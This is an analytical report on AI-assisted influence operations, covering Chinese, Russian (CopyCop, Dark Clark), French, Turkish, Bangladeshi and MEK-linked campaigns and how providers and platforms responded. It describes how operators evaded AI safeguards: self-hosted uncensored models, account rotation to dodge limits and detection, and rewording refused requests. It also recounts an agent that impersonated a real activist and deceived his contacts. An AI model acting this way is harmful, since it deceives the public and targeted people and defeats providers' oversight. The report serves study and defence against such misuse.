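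Japan's government took foreign influence operations seriously but did not publicly confirm the details of this one. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said on 27 February that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026). Takaichi's office told Reuters that it knew of suspicious foreign accounts and wanted urgent countermeasures, but it was responding to FDD's findings about the election. Parliament later approved a new national intelligence bureau. Lee's *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan’s Security Normalization* describes the bureau as part of a broad security programme, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the operation's few hashtags.

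### The claim about local models

The user's updates described systematic use of AI to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents. The teams apparently did most of this with open-weight models run on their own equipment. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. YOLOv8 recognises objects in images, so it would be more useful for surveillance than for writing propaganda.

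OpenAI wrote that it could not independently confirm this claim. It is plausible, because OpenAI had previously caught users from China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails. But "experimented" could mean anything from a trial on one computer to daily use by 300 people. A police unit might also have reason to exaggerate its use of Chinese AI to its superiors.

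As far as OpenAI reported, the user also did not say that these models had helped with the Takaichi campaign. Some press coverage went further. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) said OpenAI believed the campaign had "likely" used locally hosted Chinese models, and CyberScoop wrote that the group had probably prepared it with a different model. OpenAI may have told reporters more at its briefing, but its written report concludes only that the campaign seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, which leaves open the possibility that people planned it and wrote the posts themselves.

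The operators did apparently use some kind of AI. Four of the five cartoons on the Pixiv account were labeled AI-generated, and OpenAI thought they had not come from its models. They could not have come from the three models in the monthly report either, because none of those generates images. If the labels were accurate, the operators had at least one more AI tool, which OpenAI did not identify.

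### What the refusal and the ban cost the operation

The refusal seems to have had very little effect. The user already had the main lines of attack, and a campaign based on them was running about two weeks later. OpenAI does not say whether it would otherwise have started sooner. The operators used an awkward Japanese hashtag for the first weeks. A good language model would probably have caught it, but nothing suggests that the user would have asked ChatGPT to check it. Better Japanese would also have made little difference to videos that got four views. By removing almost 200 accounts, platforms probably hurt the campaign much more than the refusal did.

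The ban removed the user's access to ChatGPT for editing. OpenAI did not think its models had written any of the posts it found, and the wider network carried on. In April 2026, DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) reported that Spamouflage was working against the Tibetan exile government's elections on Meta's platforms, X and Tumblr. The network did not depend on the banned account for its posts, so it would be unfair to count this continued activity as a failure of the ban.

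OpenAI gained more from the account than the operation lost when it was banned. Its investigators had no ChatGPT-written posts to search for, and found the campaign because the user had mentioned its hashtags in a status report. The same paperwork showed how many accounts the platforms had removed, which outsiders normally can't see, and linked campaigns against a Japanese politician and several Chinese dissidents that might otherwise have looked unrelated. Lyngaas compared the user's ChatGPT account to a diary in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*.

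Other Chinese operators have used ChatGPT, including two groups in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) had already described Chinese propagandists who, like this user, used ChatGPT for office work, in their case to write performance reviews for their bosses. Operators who have read these reports may now do their paperwork on local models, and providers would then lose this source of information.

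If OpenAI had closed the account in mid-October, when ChatGPT refused the plan, it would have known about the proposal to attack Takaichi but probably not that anyone had carried it out. Leaving the account open also let the user keep editing with ChatGPT for at least another two weeks. OpenAI has not published the date of the ban or said whether it was already watching the account when the status report arrived.

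## CopyCop: a Russian network that runs its own models

The evidence that Chinese police teams use local models comes from one user's reports. There is much stronger evidence that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, also uses them. CopyCop apparently wrote articles with an OpenAI model in 2023, but by 2025 it was very likely using open-weight models on its own server, which AI companies can't block by closing an account.

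Recorded Future, a security company, named the network in May 2024 in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*. Other researchers call it Storm-1516. The company's Insikt Group analysts believe that John Mark Dougan runs the websites. Dougan is a former US Marine and Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow in 2016. Newsweek's *How a fugitive Florida sheriff became a Kremlin disinformation impresario* (2024) reports that he denied any connection with DCWeekly, an early site in the network, but that researchers at Clemson University traced the site to an IP address belonging to him.

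Most articles on the sites are ordinary news that a language model has rewritten from real outlets, often with a slant against Ukraine and Western governments. These articles mainly help a site pass for a working newspaper. The operators place invented stories among them and support them with forged documents or videos of supposed whistleblowers. Friendly influencers then spread the invented stories on social media.

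### What AI changed at DCWeekly

DCWeekly posed as a news outlet in Washington. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced their names with its own. On 20 September it switched to rewritten articles. One of the first contained a note that it was "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". A model's output can name the wrong model, so the version is uncertain.

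The abrupt switch let Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compare the same operation with and without AI. They had downloaded nearly everything on the site before the BBC and Clemson exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda*, their paper in *PNAS Nexus*, covers 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the period before the slump as their baseline, which gives a smaller and fairer figure. They could not rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. The model seems to have saved work beyond the writing, because some articles included a score for the source story's importance, with reasons, which the operators presumably used to decide what to publish.

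The researchers also tested whether the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical method that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of that mix:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The paper calls this almost double, but the increase is about 55%. The average measures how mixed a typical article is, not how varied the site is. A site with one article on football, one on tax and one on Ukraine could score zero.

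The change in sources is better evidence of wider coverage. Before it used AI, the site relied on a few outlets that already had the slant the operators wanted. AI let them add that slant to stories from Fox News and translate Russian state media into English.

In another test, an automated classifier rated from 0 to 1 how well various topics described the articles. Between June and October 2023, the average rating rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. Hamas attacked Israel that October, but the ratings for guns and crime still rose when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the increase may have come from copying different outlets.

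For the persuasion test, Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after. They analysed answers from 880 American adults, balanced by age, gender and politics, who rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility rating differed by only 0.012 between the two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

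So the operators published far more without any clear loss of persuasiveness. But the test used only ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest difference. It also measured the effect on people who had agreed to read the articles, but most of DCWeekly's output may have had very few readers. The results apply to the model the site used in 2023, which was probably better at following instructions than the small models the network seems to have adopted later.

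### The evidence for a self-hosted model

Citing Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service, The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had funded Dougan (opening of the story quoted in Dissent, 2024, *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*). Some of the payments came after his sites had trouble accessing Western AI systems that spring and he needed another way to generate content.

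The US Treasury gave a similar account on 31 December 2024, when it imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank that Dougan works with. According to the Treasury's statement, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*, the center had built a server for generative AI tools, and the GRU had helped pay for it.

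Insikt added technical evidence in Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). In a June 2025 interview with French media, Dougan said he did not rely on commercial AI services, and a script visible on screen used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Insikt also found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with local models, on a web domain linked to Dougan. Open WebUI can also connect to hosted models, so the page alone is weak evidence. But it is consistent with the other findings, and Insikt judged it "very likely" that the network was using self-hosted models.

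Insikt was less sure which model it was. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Uncensored models have been altered so that they rarely refuse requests. A CopyCop article from February 2025 also contained a stray sentence giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Insikt settled on a version of Llama with a similar cutoff, March 2023, and named the two most popular uncensored variants as likely candidates.

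That is an educated guess. The dates differ by two months, although models often get their own dates wrong. Dougan also may not have chosen a popular variant. The report describes both candidates as versions of Llama 3.1, but their names suggest the earlier Llama 3. This casts little doubt on the finding that the network ran its own model, which rests mainly on other evidence.

In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. According to *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, the data includes a simulation of a program that Dougan developed to distribute disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. CORRECTIV spot-checked the data, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in it. The source, who wanted to remain anonymous, said the data was incomplete.

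The leak also supports the earlier reports about money. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that Dougan's GRU contact regularly sent him proof of payment for running his fake websites. Those payments date from 2022 and 2023, before the network's trouble with Western AI, so they don't confirm who paid for the AI server. The contact used the cover name Khoroshevsky, which the Post also found in its documents, according to the reprint in the Sun Journal.

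### Why the network moved

Nobody has established publicly why CopyCop stopped using Western AI services. The Post's phrase, "difficulty accessing", could mean that a provider banned the accounts, that it blocked users in Russia more strictly, or that a payment failed. If a provider did ban the accounts, it pushed the network onto a system that the provider could no longer monitor.

Refusals or unwanted answers may have contributed. At the round table Dougan complained that there were no very good models "to amplify Russian news" and said he wanted to train them "from the Russian perspective". He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train them on. But DCWeekly's hosted model had produced slanted articles when instructed to. Some included notes that the text favoured Republicans and Trump, or took a cynical tone towards NATO, as the instructions required.

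The Treasury gave a different reason for the server, saying it let the operation avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block it. That reason concerns companies that rent out servers, so it doesn't explain why Dougan needed a new model. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* paraphrased the Treasury's reason as a wish to avoid detection, but Dougan doesn't seem to have been very secretive about his methods, since he talked about them in public and showed his code on television.

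There is little evidence that Dougan moved to save money, although a model without usage fees would suit an operation that rewrites thousands of articles. The GRU reportedly paid for the server, so cost may not have mattered much to him. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the same spring the access problems began, so the network may have moved partly because a good enough free model had just become available.

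Uncensored models are also easy to find. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safety training. The study tested 20 of these models on unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation. They complied far more often than unmodified models, which complied 19.2% of the time on average.

### Sites, text and audience

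CopyCop grew after the move. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new websites between January and September 2025, in addition to 94 that targeted Germany's federal election. The new ones included 35 supposed American news outlets and at least 141 French ones. A fake fact-checking organisation called Truefact published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. Other sites targeted Canada and Armenia.

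The total of about 300 exaggerates the number of separate outlets. The operators copied many of the French sites to second addresses, and Recorded Future's list of French sites includes more than 30 of these copies. Without them, there are roughly 100 French outlets. Gnida Project's *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* reports that the German sites also carried mostly the same material, which AI had rewritten separately for each site.

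The network's publishing was often careless. One article ended with a note about its "objective and factual" tone, and another site published a model's request for more context because the text it had been given was unclear. Several Truefact sites still had the sample name from their design template, "The World Times". Insikt thinks uncensored models are partly to blame, because the changes that stop a model from refusing can also make it worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but DCWeekly published similar stray notes when it used OpenAI's model. The more basic problem in both periods was that nobody checked the articles before publication.

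These mistakes may not have hurt the network much, because few people seem to have read the rewritten news. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found in 2024 that social media accounts amplified the AI-generated content only to a limited extent. Of the 35 American sites in the 2025 report, 29 had only republished other outlets' news, and Insikt had found no mention of those 29 on social media.

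The invented stories reached many more people. Wack and colleagues wrote that tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Newsweek reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than 37 million views for the network's stories by 2024, though some may be repeat views. Recorded Future wrote that CopyCop's stories routinely reached Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and had reached Five before.

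That is much further than Stop News or A2Z got, but the self-hosted model doesn't explain the difference. The yacht story spread in 2023, before the move to self-hosting, and Recorded Future attributes the reach to influencers and to invented material that the think tank probably prepared. An operation that depends on a few striking fakes can manage with a mediocre text generator, so losing AI entirely would probably have made CopyCop's sites look emptier without stopping its most successful stories.

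### Who can still act

Meta cannot recall the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. But CopyCop still needs servers, web addresses, social media accounts and money, and other organisations control access to those.

Web hosts can take a site offline. Recorded Future traced the 35 American sites to a single server address owned by Akamai and found that most of them also used Cloudflare to hide their location. Both companies are American, and Recorded Future reported no action by either. According to Insikt, the copies of the French sites were almost certainly a precaution against takedowns, since a story can stay online at one address after a host or registrar removes the other.

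Pressure on a host or similar supplier can disrupt a network, at least for a while. Another Russian network, Doppelganger, relied on a Ukrainian service provider, which blocked its Russian customer after journalists at CORRECTIV asked about it. Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024) reported in *Doppelganger* that the spread of the network's fake websites then largely stopped, although they were describing the success of their own investigation. CopyCop would be harder to stop this way because it used several hosts, including one in Russia.

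Domain registrars, which sell web addresses, could look for bulk purchases. CopyCop's operators registered the 35 American domains on a single day in January 2025 and used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register French ones. Recorded Future published lists of both, which registrars and email companies could use to find related accounts. Its report doesn't mention any registrar cancelling a domain.

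Even if registrars did cancel the domains, the operators could replace them quickly. They registered 120 new ones between 10 and 12 May 2024, starting the day after Recorded Future's first report. The quick start suggests that they had already planned some of the expansion, but exposure clearly didn't deter them. Recorded Future (2024) found more than 1,000 fake journalist profiles on those 120 sites, so AI had made it easy to give replacement sites invented staff as well as articles.

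Social media companies can limit the operation's audience, which probably matters more to it than the number of sites. Newsweek reported that YouTube removed most of Dougan's RT-financed videos in 2023, within days of a NewsGuard report. About two weeks later, Dougan posted a new YouTube video that attacked NewsGuard and showed an aerial picture of its co-chief executive's home. YouTube later removed his channel, but influencers still pass on the network's stories from their own accounts. In 2025, a fake Albertan separatist group in the network had new channels on YouTube and TikTok.

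Sanctions authorities can freeze an operator's assets and forbid companies to do business with it. The US sanctioned the think tank and its founder in December 2024, and the EU sanctioned Dougan and others in 2025. But the operators registered the 35 American domains four weeks after the US sanctions, and still put the sites on an American company's server. The host may not have known who its customer was.

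Freezing Dougan's assets probably cost him little. Lyndell (2026) reports in *Johnny on the spot*, an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider, that in 2022 a friend had to send him some of the 165,000 roubles (just under $2,000) he needed to show to get a Russian residence permit. Sanctions could do more harm to intermediaries outside Russia. The Treasury said the GRU had also paid facilitators based in the United States, who have more to lose from American law than someone in Moscow.

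AI companies can still keep their own chatbots from repeating CopyCop's stories. Recorded Future warned that a chatbot that searches the web may find the same false claim on several of the network's sites and treat each site as independent confirmation. According to the company, Dougan said in January 2025 that influencing AI models was a goal. Recorded Future recommended that AI and search companies exclude these sites from their results, which would work no matter which model wrote the articles.

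None of these measures had stopped the network by 2026. In December 2025 the German government summoned Russia's ambassador over interference in the federal election, but Hock reported that Storm-1516 went on to target the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. Dougan was more worried about the Russian authorities. In March 2026, as Russia blocked Telegram and tightened its restrictions on VPNs, he complained to friends in Moscow that if this continued, it would "shut us off completely".

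## Companies that sell influence and build it on a provider's model

CopyCop's operators now run their own model. Other operators still use hosted models and have built their own software on top, sometimes to sell to clients. The provider then mostly receives requests that the software has put together, and the people who want the propaganda may never use the model themselves.

STOIC, the Israeli firm that OpenAI and Meta exposed in May 2024, used AI more simply. According to Michigan Public, the operation used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent names and biographies for fake accounts. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and praised Israel's military to audiences in the United States, Canada and Israel. OpenAI also found some activity aimed at elections in India, which suggests the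 firm had more than one client.

OpenAI's Nimmo said at the time that AI gave such operations more text and better translations but didn't help them distribute this material credibly. Firms have since tried to automate distribution too. The A2Z operator's service used Claude to decide when each persona should comment, and two firms in Anthropic's September 2026 report had networks of fake outlets and accounts to publish what Claude wrote.

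### LKM Company

Anthropic traced one Claude account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The account supplied articles to about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles and spread them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

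In every request, the network told Claude to write the article in the same structure, format it as a web page, keep it to an exact length, and include three or four links to other pages on the site. Software could then publish the articles automatically. They were meant to raise the sites' position in search results. Some were original and others were rewrites of real journalists' work, and the network signed them with the names of invented reporters.

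In its rewrites, the operation gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences, added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Its main audiences were in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Because the sites had no consistent ideology, Anthropic concluded that LKM took whichever side a client was paying for.

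That conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic did not identify any client. Its best lead was a group of 318 articles about the Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and its tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic thought customers with a stake in that conflict might have commissioned them, and found no evidence that any government was directing the work. But they made up less than 4% of all the articles. The rest may have served other clients or, as at CopyCop, may have been filler that made the sites look like newspapers. An advertising agency could also make money from 70 well-ranked websites by selling links and advertising space, without any political client.

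On 11 September 2025 the sites revealed their connection by publishing almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Someone had registered all the domains from France within ten weeks, and the sites shared one hosting setup, which let Anthropic connect them to a single Claude account. These clues came from the published websites. A single request to rewrite an article and add internal links would look like routine work for an advertising agency, and Anthropic does not report that Claude refused any such requests.

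Anthropic rated the network Category Two and wrote that it had disrupted the operation early, "before it could build an authentic audience". But the operators created most of the fake X accounts in June and July 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards. The network therefore had at least four months to find readers. It probably failed more because of its articles than because of how quickly Anthropic banned it.

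LKM does not appear to have replied publicly. In Brazil, Batista (2026) covered the case under the headline *Manipulação política antes das eleições?* ("Political manipulation before the elections?"). Anthropic did not say which Brazilian politicians, if any, the articles favoured.

### BBS Bilisim's election platform

The operator of another Claude account built and ran an election platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic reported "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and said the company sold access to it. The platform posed as a defensive tool against cyber threats and disinformation, but its documentation described it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

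Claude helped build nearly every part of it. The operators loaded census figures, election data and millions of voter records into a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts. Dashboard users could set how many artificial views a target should receive.

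The platform also ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from May 2026. The site took real Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it under invented bylines. It also republished articles from Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets, such as Xinhua and Sputnik, as if they were independent Malaysian journalism. The operators also produced fake intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. According to Anthropic, the operators invented the allegations, and Claude found nothing to support them when it researched them.

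Claude refused some of this work, wholly or in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept pursuing the same goal. Most of the platform's parts also have innocent uses, since political parties study census data and companies track how often people view their posts. Rewording a request could therefore be enough to hide what a part was for.

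Nobody has publicly identified a paying client. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The request could have been a job for a client or a demonstration meant to win one. The operator also sought a contract with the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the national regulator. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation* (2026) stated more firmly that it was unsuccessful.

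The Turkish news site 12punto reported in *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) that Anthropic had also found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government ordered the operation, and did not know who had paid for it. That statement does not appear in the text of Anthropic's case study.

### Replies from Istanbul and Kuala Lumpur

BBS denied the accusation on 11 September, the day after Anthropic published its report. In a statement on LinkedIn, it said it had no "involvement, knowledge, or approval", according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The company said it was investigating whether someone, possibly a person previously associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It promised to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings.

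DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports that BBS gave a different defence, that it had been confused with a company of a similar name. If both reports are accurate, BBS has suggested both that Anthropic named the wrong company and that somebody misused BBS's name.

Anthropic published domains, server addresses and code repositories from the operation, but its case study does not explain how these link the operation to BBS or say whose name the Claude account was registered under. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a former associate ran the platform without the owners' knowledge.

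The MCMC also issued a denial on 11 September. According to Haizan (2026), in *Laporan Anthropic*, it said that it had no part in the activities Anthropic described, that they were outside its mandate, and that it was studying the report. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reported that the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association and the Barisan Nasional coalition had called for a joint investigation and stronger laws before the next general election.

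The investigation has made little progress. In mid-November the communications ministry told parliament that the MCMC was seeking more information from Anthropic and would then decide what to do (*AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda*, 2026, an AFP story carried by the Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet). On 23 November the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said there was nothing new because Anthropic had not answered. One member of parliament complained that Teo had given the same reply on 11 November (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*).

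This is the government's account of the delay. The MCMC is in an awkward position because it is investigating an operator who wanted it as a client, and one of the operation's known requests would have benefited the prime minister. A provider might reasonably be careful about what it gave such an investigator. But the delay also shows how little a national regulator can do with a threat report alone. The MCMC has the name of a foreign company, which denies everything, and the account records that might settle the matter are in the United States.

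### One script and 29 accounts

The Bangladeshi operator worked alone, lived in Gaibandha District and promoted the Awami League, which lost power after the uprising of 2024. The operator used invented stories to accuse the party's rivals of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for any of this.

The operator's program, called "fake_news_3.py", saved each batch of Claude's stories in cloud folders. Other software turned the stories into audio and video, and another script scheduled the videos on YouTube far in advance. The operator also meant to use the material in livestreams on Facebook and TikTok. After setup, the operation needed little human attention.

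The batch sizes allow a rough estimate of how much the operator used each account. At 15 headlines per run, the known total of 1,500 headlines took 100 runs, and the totals for stories and image prompts give the same number. That is an average of only three or four runs for each of the 29 accounts, though the real average may be higher because Anthropic's totals are minimums. Anthropic wrote that the operator rotated accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. With so few runs on each account, losing any one of them would have disrupted the operator's work very little.

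The operator's purpose was unusually plain from the program's name and from messages that Anthropic found. In the messages, the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and asked for stories that were "hot and aggressive" but simple enough for villagers to understand. The intended audience was rural Awami League supporters who could not read well. Anthropic reports no refusals and does not reproduce the program's prompts, so it is unclear how much of the purpose Claude could have recognised from a single request.

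### The MEK and the "Viktor" platform

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, usually called the MEK, is an exiled group that opposes both the Islamic Republic and a return to monarchy. Anthropic linked a network of Claude users to the MEK and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, and found that at least four of the users worked for the council's official media outlets.

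Unlike LKM, these users were promoting their own movement. However, they often used the phrase "per our contract", so some may have been paid contractors. A committee approved material, and editors passed their corrections up to managers. Anthropic thought someone was probably assigning the work centrally but could not establish how much control the MEK's leaders had.

The users worked through a shared platform for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and limited supervision. Each workspace had its own memory files, which the users filled with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. This let the agent keep producing material without someone directing each session. One user stored the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse.

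Anthropic names the platform, "Viktor", only in a caption, where it describes Viktor as Claude-based. It does not say who makes Viktor or whether outsiders can buy it. If Viktor is a commercial product, its maker was probably Anthropic's API customer, and the people linked to the MEK were the maker's end users. If those people built Viktor themselves, they were Anthropic's customers. Anthropic found that they did not share account infrastructure, which is consistent with separate subscriptions to one product but also with colleagues who each connected their own Claude account. Anthropic wrote that it "banned the accounts", but readers can't tell whether those accounts were with Anthropic or another company without knowing what Viktor is.

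The agent wrote propaganda, and in the most serious example it also impersonated a real activist. The users gave it access to a copy of the activist's Telegram account and told it in Persian that it was now that person. It read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn the style and then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved.

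The operation also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and used it to profile people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It made psychological profiles of dozens of people using almost 52,000 archived messages. It sent one invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

Anthropic put this operation in Category Two and could not confirm how many real people had engaged with it. The profiles could still do great harm if the Iranian authorities obtained them, because they sorted Iranians by politics and arrest history. Anthropic does not report any refusals, even of requests for impersonation.

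### Telling covert work from ordinary marketing

Anthropic found all four operations itself, but its responses differed.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What it banned | What it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company | An existing investigation into influence operations in the region | The account holders and the organisation | A sample of the fake outlets, their X accounts and the identifier of their shared hosting |
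| BBS Bilisim | Internal detection systems | The account | Domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts |
| Bangladesh | Internal investigations | The accounts | Indicators, including the scripts and output format, which it also sent to the platforms that carried the videos |
| MEK | Internal investigations | The accounts | Social media handles and websites |

The LKM case is the only one in which Anthropic said it had also banned the organisation. It may have banned BBS without saying so, but its evidence there consisted of "links" that BBS disputes, and a provider needs to be fairly sure it has the right firm before banning the whole firm.

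Anthropic says that in two of its nine influence cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business. It does not say which two, but they are presumably LKM and the Kenyan marketer described earlier. The firms' political and commercial requests can be almost identical. A shop may want 50 short posts for the same reason a minister does, and an honest agency also adapts one article for several countries, fits it to a set length and adds links for search engines.

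Some requests reveal a deception, such as the Kenyan marketer's instruction to make posts look spontaneous. But the marketer wanted this for shops too, so the instruction didn't show that the posts were political. LKM's requests seem to have revealed even less. Opposite versions of one story look suspicious only to somebody who compares them, and a fake newsroom is obvious only to somebody who visits the website and looks for its staff.

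Providers have an advantage here because they can compare thousands of requests from one account, while a model usually judges only the request in front of it. But even a complete record of requests would rarely include the agency's invoices. Anthropic could identify the firm behind the LKM account but not who had paid for any of the articles. An agency can also easily keep its clients' names out of its prompts, since Claude can rewrite a story without them.

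A ban is harder to get right when an agency does honest work as well as political influence work. Banning the whole organisation also ends the honest work, perhaps for clients who knew nothing about the fake newspapers. If the provider closes only the account that did the political work, the agency can run its next political job through the account it uses for its work for shops.

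## Dark Clark and Russian state media: operations that reached real audiences

LKM's fake newspapers had hardly any real readers, so closing the firm's Claude account could not shrink their audience much. A few operations in the threat reports got their material into real newspapers, onto the radio or in front of large followings on X. The effect of a ban on these operations depends on how they used the model, because a ban takes away only what the model was doing.

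### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported on a group of ChatGPT users in Russia who had run a campaign across Latin America. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five on the six-point Breakout Scale, making it the first operation the company had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of the campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of it concerned domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

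OpenAI named the operation after "Mia Clark", an invented person who ran a research platform called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used the Clark identity to hire, pay and direct researchers (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. It thought the employees had worked in good faith, unaware that they were serving a Russian operation.

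Studies of the Indian diaspora had no obvious benefit for Russia. They probably helped the centre pass for a normal research group, just as rewritten news helped CopyCop's websites look legitimate. Huo reported that the operators' memos also described staff interviewing experts, which could have given the operators useful contacts.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material, but the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Antoniuk reported that some of the invented claims got so much attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. The denials are fairly good evidence of reach, since officials rarely deny stories that have gone unnoticed.

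The Category Five rating comes from a hoax in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Nationalists admire Bandera for leading a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools apparently complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian and Polish press then covered the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

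The operators' claims are unreliable on their own, because OpenAI caught them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. But Huo pointed to a report in the Peruvian outlet Extra that one event they took credit for did happen, and to a Polish article about it. So the event and the coverage were real, but the claim that a forged email caused the event seems to rest mainly on the operators' reports.

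They also claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology, an influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation and that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has reportedly taken over. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for its work to impress their superiors, Lautman wrote.

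Category Five requires a celebrity or prominent politician to repeat the message, so the rating depends on how the Polish politician came to comment. Huo says the Polish article prompted the suggestion of a ban. According to Bot Mutiny, some of the articles included the politician's reaction. If a reporter called a sympathetic politician for a quote, the story had not spread far beyond the newspaper, and Category Four would be enough. But schools held real events, which could justify Category Six because it covers concrete action. Whatever the rating, the hoax needed one convincing email in Spanish, which a person could have written without a chatbot.

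### Fake journalists and real editors

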